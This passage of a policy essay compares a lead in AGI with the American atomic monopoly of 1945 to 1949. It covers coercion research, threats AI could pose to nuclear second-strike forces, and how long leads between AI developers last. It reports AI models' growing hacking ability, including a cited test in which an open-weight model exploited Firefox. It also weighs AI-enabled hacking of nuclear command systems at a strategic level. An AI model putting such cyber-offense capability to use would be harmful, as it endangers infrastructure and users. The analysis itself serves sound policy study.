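The other reply is that AI companies have begun to treat some models as weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

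For a time, a private company decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack. According to the newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to April 20, 2026* (2026), eight European national cyber agencies had no access to Mythos while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it and acting on what it found. The comparison with the bomb predicts this kind of power over other governments.

It did not last long. By the start of May, the UK institute had found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat Mythos on advanced hacking exercises, as The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 1, 2026* (2026) reports. On 9 June Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By comparison, the United States had the only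 atomic bombs for four years and never put them on sale.

Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". They would rather invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks from any source. Automated tools that anyone can download have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend such help to schools, hospitals and power grids, which have few security experts. They admit that the change will not be smooth, noting that in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

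They also concede that their argument about slow diffusion does not apply to attackers, who can do harm without reorganising a company or waiting for a new law. This is the most serious gap in the case against the comparison. Restricting a model for a few months gives defenders only a short time to prepare, but those months might be enough for a developer that meant to attack.

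## Whether a superior weapon gives control over rivals

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the best historical test of whether a superior weapon lets one country control others. The United States had come out of World War II with the world's strongest economy, while much of the Soviet Union was in ruins. If getting a decisive weapon first gives a country control over its rivals, Stalin should have had to do what Truman wanted.

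### What the monopoly achieved

The arsenal was tiny at first. The Department of Energy (1993) gave these totals when it released the early figures:

| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

One large hydrogen bomb of the 1950s had more explosive power than all the bombs of 1949 combined. The US stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

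Truman did not learn how few bombs he had until 1947. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) quotes someone present who recalled that Truman "looked grim and gray" at the news. Planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The armed forces had about a thirtieth that many, and too few trained teams to assemble them. The planners estimated that, without a devastating atomic attack to stop them, Soviet troops could reach the Rhine within a day and would soon occupy most of Europe.

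Delivering the bombs was another problem. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* points out that American bombers could reach Moscow only from bases abroad, such as airfields in Britain. The B-36, with a range of 10,000 miles, arrived in June 1948 but was not fully operational until 1951. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and not one crew completed the mission as planned. That May, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

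While only the United States had the bomb, Stalin took most of what he wanted in Eastern Europe. Polish communists won a rigged election in January 1947, and Czechoslovak communists seized power in February 1948. In June 1948 Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb. Truman later claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

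The Soviet blockade of West Berlin offers the best evidence of the bomb's influence. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and let the world assume, wrongly, that they could carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft supplied the city, Soviet forces did not shoot them down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may well have made him careful. But he had other reasons to avoid a war, and the airlift had already shown that the blockade was not working.

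Political scientists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone change what they are doing. To dominate its rivals, a country would have to be able to compel them. The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred Stalin from attacking Western Europe, but it did not compel him to allow free elections in Poland or give up his bomb programme.

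### Why Truman did not use it to dominate

The shortage of bombs explains part of this, but it explains less by 1949, when the United States had 170. Even then, bombs could destroy Soviet cities but not occupy the country, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. It also needed its allies, because its bombers depended on British airfields and, until January 1948, Britain had a formal veto over the bomb's use.

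Truman and his advisers also did not want to start a nuclear war, partly because Truman was horrified at killing civilians. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that American leaders also did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want to be seen as the aggressor.

Some prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's ability to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the Western powers to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test had ended the monopoly.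 In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him, and Truman told the public that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

The American government also expected its monopoly to last longer than it did, which gave it less reason to start a war right away. Groves expected the monopoly to last as long as 20 years. In July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. Forecasts like these were crucial in shaping American policy, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

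Some of these restraints would be weaker for a government with AGI. It could copy its AGI as fast as it could find chips, whereas the United States took years to build a few dozen bombs. It might need fewer soldiers and allies. If it could disable a rival's weapons without killing many people, moral objections would restrain it less. Above all, people in the AI race expect any lead to be short, so a government that was ahead would feel pressure to use its advantage before losing it. The years from 1945 to 1949 show that a monopoly need not lead to domination, but they are weaker evidence that a government with AGI would hold back.

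### Nuclear threats since 1945

Later crises provide more cases, and political scientists disagree about what they show.

*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) examines 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other challengers. Challengers that had nuclear weapons when their target had none succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% in all other cases. Once the analysis allowed for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes, having nuclear weapons made no statistically significant difference. Nuclear weapons therefore do not seem to make threats either more or less effective.

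They give three reasons why nuclear threats often fail to coerce rivals. First, most demands concern territory, hostages or policies, and a nuclear weapon cannot seize a province without destroying it. Second, a state that used one to enforce such a demand would face sanctions and isolation, and would encourage other countries to build their own. Third, the survival of the state making the threat is rarely at stake, so its target doubts that it would accept those consequences. The US nuclear arsenal, for example, did not persuade Iran to release the American diplomats it took hostage in 1979.

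Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states made a smaller share of their demands over territory or leadership, the issues states care about most, than other challengers did (51% compared with 72%). Picking harder fights therefore does not seem to explain why nuclear-armed states do badly. But the sample contains only ten successful threats by nuclear-armed states, a small number to draw conclusions from. It also provides little evidence about the monopoly years, since all the failed American threats date from 1964 or later.

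Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and reached a different conclusion. The state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional forces. He argues that a state with a larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one, and its opponent backs down first.

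Each side thinks the other's data are bad. In a blog post about an earlier study by Sechser and Fuhrmann, Kroenig (2013) called their results bizarre, because some of their calculations suggest that military weakness helps a state coerce others. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither country had demanded anything of the other.

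Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, point out that both studies count crises in which nobody made a nuclear threat. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with a nuclear threat, however vague. Three succeeded, at least in part:

- American threats to keep bombing Japan in August 1945
- the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962
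- the second of two Soviet threats against China during their border conflict in 1969.

Downes and Glaser also explain why raw power predicts so little. States that expect a nuclear threat and would give in to it usually avoid the crisis. Those that still enter one care a great deal about the issue, so the stronger side has no clear advantage. Surprise changes this, as it did for Japan, which had entered the war before anyone had an atomic bomb and whose leaders had to take the bomb into account all at once. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, likewise find that a larger arsenal helps in crises between states with similar arsenals, but not in very unequal ones. In those, the much weaker state has already conceded everything except what it considers vital.

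This helps reconcile the two sides, and it suggests how an AGI leader's threats might work. Rivals that had lived with the leader's superiority for years would give way on small matters and refuse on large ones, so the leader would gain less than its power suggested. An unforeseen new weapon might win it much more, but Japan is a poor guide to how much, because it was already losing the war badly and could not retaliate.

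### Why nuclear deterrence matters more than the race

Truman could not control the Soviet Union even when it had no nuclear weapons. To dominate Russia or China, a country with AGI would first have to stop them from retaliating with their nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AGI race. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner's rivals can still destroy it, so it will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, nuclear powers will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate, which will make the world very dangerous whoever wins.

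For example, they say the United States could let more people order a launch, so that assassinating the president would not delay retaliation. A country could build a "dead hand", a system that launches its missiles automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A weak state could hide a large stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, since enough explosions anywhere might cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences could not stop this, because the bombs would never be launched. All these measures would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

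The argument is a good reason to fear the race, but it does not show that winning is worthless. Goldstein and Salib accept that if one country disarmed all the others, it could demand tribute or annex much of the world. A government that thinks this likely may conclude that it has to win, however dangerous the race is. The desperate measures are also more believable as revenge than as threats. A state might threaten to destroy itself and everyone else to prevent an invasion, but hardly anyone would believe the same threat in a trade dispute.

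In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss three ways AI might undermine a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before their crews can fire them, block the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean for months at a time. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are very quiet, and shipping is making the oceans louder. Submarines have sometimes collided because neither crew knew the other was there.

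AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals that mean little on their own. A steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and a submerged submarine may leave a faint wake that a satellite can pick up. Software could compare these signs with sonar recordings and intercepted messages, while underwater drones followed up the best leads. The Modern War Institute suggests that tiny changes in water temperature might also be detectable.

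Physical obstacles to tracking submarines would remain. Underwater drones have short ranges and can't easily communicate secretly, so covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could destroy them. Russia and China also keep most of their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Any navy could mislead hunters by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker or using drones that imitate one. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

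The one partial precedent for a breakthrough is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines. The Navy was at times good at this between the 1960s and the 1980s, because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The advantage was never enough for a disarming attack, and it faded.

Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, are a better target for AI. The United States probably already has more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. The software would only need to narrow each truck's location to an area small enough for an attacker to cover with nuclear explosions.

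A defender can protect its mobile missile launchers cheaply. Crews can hide them under netting, in tunnels and beneath bridges, drive them faster, move them at night or under cloud, and add dummy trucks. In a crisis, the government could also shoot down satellites. Most of these measures do not require AI as capable as the rival's.

The attacker also has to destroy every target at almost the same moment. Suppose a country has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys them all only 37% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, at least one survives about one time in ten. In practice the failures would probably cluster, since a method that hides one launcher can hide many. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

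### Disrupting command systems

An attacker that could not find all of a rival's nuclear weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Better tracking could expose mobile command posts, but it would not help destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

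Hacking is the more plausible threat, and the hardest to assess. Disrupting a command network for only a few hours might give an attacker time to hunt down more submarines and launchers. AI has also become much better at hacking since Winter-Levy and Lalwani spoke, as the release of Mythos showed.

Disconnecting a network from the internet protects it less than some sceptics suggest. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says that AGI would have no reliable way around such a gap, but the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian machines that had no internet connection. Variety protects command systems better, because they use different frequencies and software, and some hardly use digital technology at all. A hacker would need lasting access to many of them, and the longer the hacker stayed in a network, the more likely someone would be to notice. The hacker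 also could not rehearse the attack on the real systems, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

Cutting a government off from its forces may not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still has it.

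Governments could make their own nuclear command systems more vulnerable by adding AI to them. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that officers under pressure may trust a machine too much, and that an enemy could feed it false information. He worries mainly that leaders might launch by mistake, but an attacker could also use this weakness to try to prevent retaliation.

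### Missile defence

A missile from Russia or China travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound and reaches the United States in less than 30 minutes. In that time, a defender has to detect the launch, predict the path and hit the warhead. Current American defences could probably stop a single missile but not a large attack.

AI could help missile defenders tell warheads from decoys, decide faster and perhaps design lighter, cheaper interceptors. But a decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor, so an attacker can add decoys faster than the defender can respond. The attacker can also test misleading decoys in view of enemy sensors to spoil the data that the defender's AI learns from.

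Cost is another obstacle. Winter-Levy mentions an American missile defense plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AGI that ran fully automated factories could cut that cost greatly, which makes this obstacle less permanent than the others. But rivals would see the factories and interceptors and could respond before the system was finished.

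A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory before a war.

### A century of military science in a decade

Most of these estimates assume that technology improves at about its usual pace. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if that assumption were wrong.

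Their example supposes that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, scientists would have made a century of progress and would have sensors otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for decades. Before the last one's first patrol, undersea sensing would be about 50 years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

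Pruet and colleagues do not predict when or whether research will speed up as much as in this example, but they name superconductors as one possible route. Superconductors can detect the faint magnetic trace of a metal hull, but only at very low temperatures. Researchers are using AI to look for ones that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to deploy at sea. At the time of the paper, they had no confirmed breakthrough.

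The calculation is a good reason not to rely on a 20-year forecast that doesn't account for AGI. It gives less reason to expect that submarines will become easy to find, because faster research would also help engineers build quieter submarines and better decoys. A navy would still have to manufacture the new sensors and place them across an ocean.

Much therefore depends on whether rivals can adapt as fast as the leader advances. Winter-Levy says that if they cannot, there will be periods when one country's arsenal is unusually vulnerable. He thinks the most dangerous advances would be those that are hard for rivals to detect. Rivals would see a navy filling the ocean with sensors, but might never learn that an intelligence agency had found a much better way to analyse pictures it already had.

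Pruet and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, think that the prospect of a rival gaining a sudden, decisive advantage gives a weaker country a strong reason to strike first, while gradual improvement would not. But nobody can tell governments which to expect, and Pruet and colleagues think this uncertainty may have created "a period of false stability", in which governments do nothing.

### Whether a government would take the risk

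Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The report would be certain only if the system had detected every decoy and deception, including those that China had designed with its own AI. An attack on those weapons might involve hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, and nobody could test it in advance. The first-strike formula implies that even a fairly small chance of failure makes such an attack irrational unless the prize is enormous.

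Some strategists think AI would not have to disarm a rival completely to be useful. US policy has long rested on the same reasoning, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI could cut a retaliatory attack from 300 warheads to five, American threats would become more believable, and China might give way in a crisis that it would otherwise have been willing to risk. Most academics disagree. They think that if 10% of Russia's arsenal survived, the damage would be so great that destroying the other 90% would hardly matter.

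AGI might weaken deterrence without destroying it, which complicates the choice that Goldstein and Salib describe. The leader would then gain some power to coerce nuclear rivals, and the rivals would have some reason to strike early or build more weapons. This outcome seems more likely than either perfect deterrence or complete disarmament, at least for a while.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike forces to survive unless AI improves too fast for rivals to respond. They are probably right about the next few years, since an attacker would have to solve several hard problems at once without making a mistake. They are less sure about a very fast intelligence explosion, but even then they expect physics to limit what AI can do, and politics and bureaucracy to slow its use. They also warn that countries would disperse their launchers, build more warheads and give more officers the power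 to fire them, and that each of these steps makes an accident more likely.

### What an AGI leader would still gain

If deterrence held, a country with AGI could not safely invade Russia or China, but it could gain a great deal elsewhere.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers rarely risk their own destruction to protect another country. The United States did not threaten nuclear war when Russia invaded Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI leader to win many more wars against countries without nuclear weapons, and perhaps to start more of them. They think the loser of the race could still defend itself but could no longer police the world. If China had AGI first, for example, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

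A quick victory could also force a nuclear-armed opponent to either accept the loss or risk a much larger war to reverse it. Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, warned in 2021 that China might use its local military superiority to seize Taiwan and present the island's allies with "new facts on the ground", as *Threading the Needle* (2025) recounts. AGI could make such victories possible in more places by allowing them to be won faster and with fewer resources.

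Weisiger thinks the battlefield advantage would be smaller than this suggests. Even the best plan against a well-prepared defence may involve heavy losses, however clever the planner. Germany's 1940 invasion of France was a brilliant gamble, but quicker French and British generals could have defeated it. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's new drones with jamming and nets. An army with AGI would lose equipment quickly and need factories to replace it. AI might also help defenders more than attackers. He expects the largest gap to be between armies that use AI well and those that hardly use it, and much of that advantage would come before AGI.

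Winning battles also does not guarantee political control. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they have not persuaded its government to give up what it cares about most. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers often depends less on strength than on which side cares more and will accept more risk.

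This fits the weaker version of the case for being first. As long as the other nuclear powers could strike back, the leader would gain a lot, perhaps for years, but not a decisive strategic advantage.

Russian and Chinese missiles would not stop an American president, or the head of an AI company, from using AGI against other Americans.

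## How long a lead in AI lasts

The United States tested its first atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union tested one. In late 2026, by contrast, the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are weeks or a few months apart, and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is about three months behind the leader. Whoever builds AGI first may therefore have a much shorter monopoly than Truman's four years with the bomb, which were not enough for him to control the Soviet Union.

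Even a short lead can matter a lot if AI improves quickly. In three months of 1946, the United States added a few bombs to its stockpile, whereas in three months of 2026, AI models nearly doubled the length of the software tasks they could complete.

### How close the developers are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were on average eight points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. At that rate two points equal roughly a month, so Google was about six weeks behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 11 November Anthropic's Claude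 Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, about two and a half months of progress beyond the October leaders.

The company in first place changes often. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with 58 points on 23 October. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and the best-known models from OpenAI and Google had 53. Five days later, a Google model available only to selected users ranked first. By 18 November, Anthropic was first again and OpenAI was second.

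For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first matched or beat its score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to it, 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

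These gaps have shrunk. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a similar method, estimates that the gap fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score of 160 fell between those of OpenAI's best models of March and April. The leading models had reached 171, though some of these scores came from only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

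### Unreleased models and other gaps in the figures

All these figures compare publicly available models, and companies have better ones in-house. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, which was still unreleased, had made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, Axios reported. If a leader keeps its best model to itself for three months and its follower releases everything at once, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six. But the follower may also hold models back, and if it does so for longer than the leader, the real gap is smaller than the public one.

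AI companies can also get more out of the same model than their customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that the companies use their AI with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. A score for one copy of a model doesn't reflect this difference.

The measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions were public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so public scores probably make the followers look closer than they are.

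The hacking gap may be partly deliberate. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the model's weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that can do this can keep a more dangerous version for itself or its government.

A follower that loses every comparison with the leader can still do serious harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. A six-month lead in hacking might help a country attack its rivals, but it would not stop them from attacking back.

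### How followers catch up

Followers have the advantage of knowing what works. Even a company that publishes nothing about how it built a product shows that the product is possible by selling it. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and kept the training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count. DeepSeek then published its method, which helped other developers.

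Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, its main rival. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. By contrast, physicists at Los Alamos had no rival American bomb project to join.

Spies can shorten a lead much more abruptly. Someone who steals a trained model can close the gap in a day if they have the chips to run it. They would still need their own researchers and chips to build the next version.

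Selling a model also exposes it to distillation. A rival sends it a huge number of questions, trains a weaker model on the answers and gets some of the benefit of an expensive training programme for the price of the questions. The copy usually falls short of the original, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. It also requires access to the original, which gives a company a reason not to sell its best model.

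### What protects a lead

Chips are the hardest thing for a follower to copy. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, about half of the world's AI computing power is less than nine months old, and a country that could get no more chips would lose half its share in nine months.

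The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The restrictions have not produced a lead of years. Moonshot is only about three months behind, even though China has far fewer chips. One reason is that Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

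If Moonshot released only one model a year, still about two months behind the leaders, it would be about 14 months behind just before each new release. Other Chinese companies might release models in between, though they would face the same chip shortage. Amodei wants tighter controls on both chips and distillation. The two make sense together, because a company short of chips has more reason to copy other companies' models.

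Chips would protect a lead even better once AI did most AI research. If two companies had equally good models but one had seven times as many chips, that company could run about seven times as many automated researchers, or let each one run more experiments. Their published models might be a few weeks apart even while the company with more chips was pulling ahead.

The best models bring in the most money, which their developers can spend on chips. Interconnects AI observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model because it can do valuable things that others cannot, but that they switch to cheap open models for each task once those are good enough. To keep its revenue high, a leader therefore has to keep finding new tasks that cheaper models can't do. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. A leader that stopped improving its models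 for three months would soon have to cut its prices to compete.

Secrecy also helps a lead last. In 2016, OpenAI's founders called openness the right strategy for the time being. But when the nonprofit METR studied AI research at Anthropic for a safety assessment in 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

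### What a lead of a few months is worth

If AI ability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's AI better by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

METR measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months.

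| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6.5 months | 1.9 times | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | about 100 times |

A three-month lead has become more valuable since early 2025, even though the lead itself has not grown. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, and a follower three months behind would manage about 15. If the doubling time for task length halved again, the same follower would manage only about eight and a half hours when the leader managed 27.

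A model that can do tasks twice as long does not make its owner twice as powerful. The difference decides a contest only when one side's model can do something important that the other's can't. Both sides can attack a power company if a 15-hour task is long enough to find a flaw in its software, and neither can find a submarine if that takes a large team a year. *METR Time Horizons* also points out that its measure of task length covers mainly coding, which AI companies have worked especially hard to improve.

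The measurements are uncertain. In January METR (2026) put the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times its best estimate, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. An error that large would exceed the 1.8-fold difference a three-month lead makes.

The formula also assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind as progress speeds up, which might not be true. If followers copy faster as their own AI improves, the lead could shrink from three months to one and a half, and the ratio would stay at 1.8 despite the faster doubling. If AI speeds up only the leader's research, the lead will grow in months as well as in ratio.

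### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that AI development is accelerating is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and looked at internal data on test scores, training and staffing, including data on unreleased models.

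The figure rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the explanation.

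This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal scores make that argument very hard to defend. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, so outsiders cannot check them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than the effect on progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes partly from using more chips for training, which AI research does not speed up in the short run. Better algorithms therefore have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. And finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter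 equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × chips)

Making progress two to three times as fast with the same chips requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally put the figure at about 12. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the employees were guessing and Cotra's model is very simple.

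By the same reasoning, the speed-up may not keep producing further speed-ups indefinitely. As ideas get harder to find, Anthropic needs ever more help from AI just to maintain its new pace. But METR saw no obvious obstacle to a further speed-up over the next year, and Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that time. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

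In October, Google DeepMind reported that its AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and investment in the organisation (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

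The two statements can both be true. AI might do much of the work while harder problems and the remaining human tasks keep the overall pace steady, or the situation might have changed between the two statements. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence that Google has sped up as Anthropic has, because it lacked the measurements that the October report contained.

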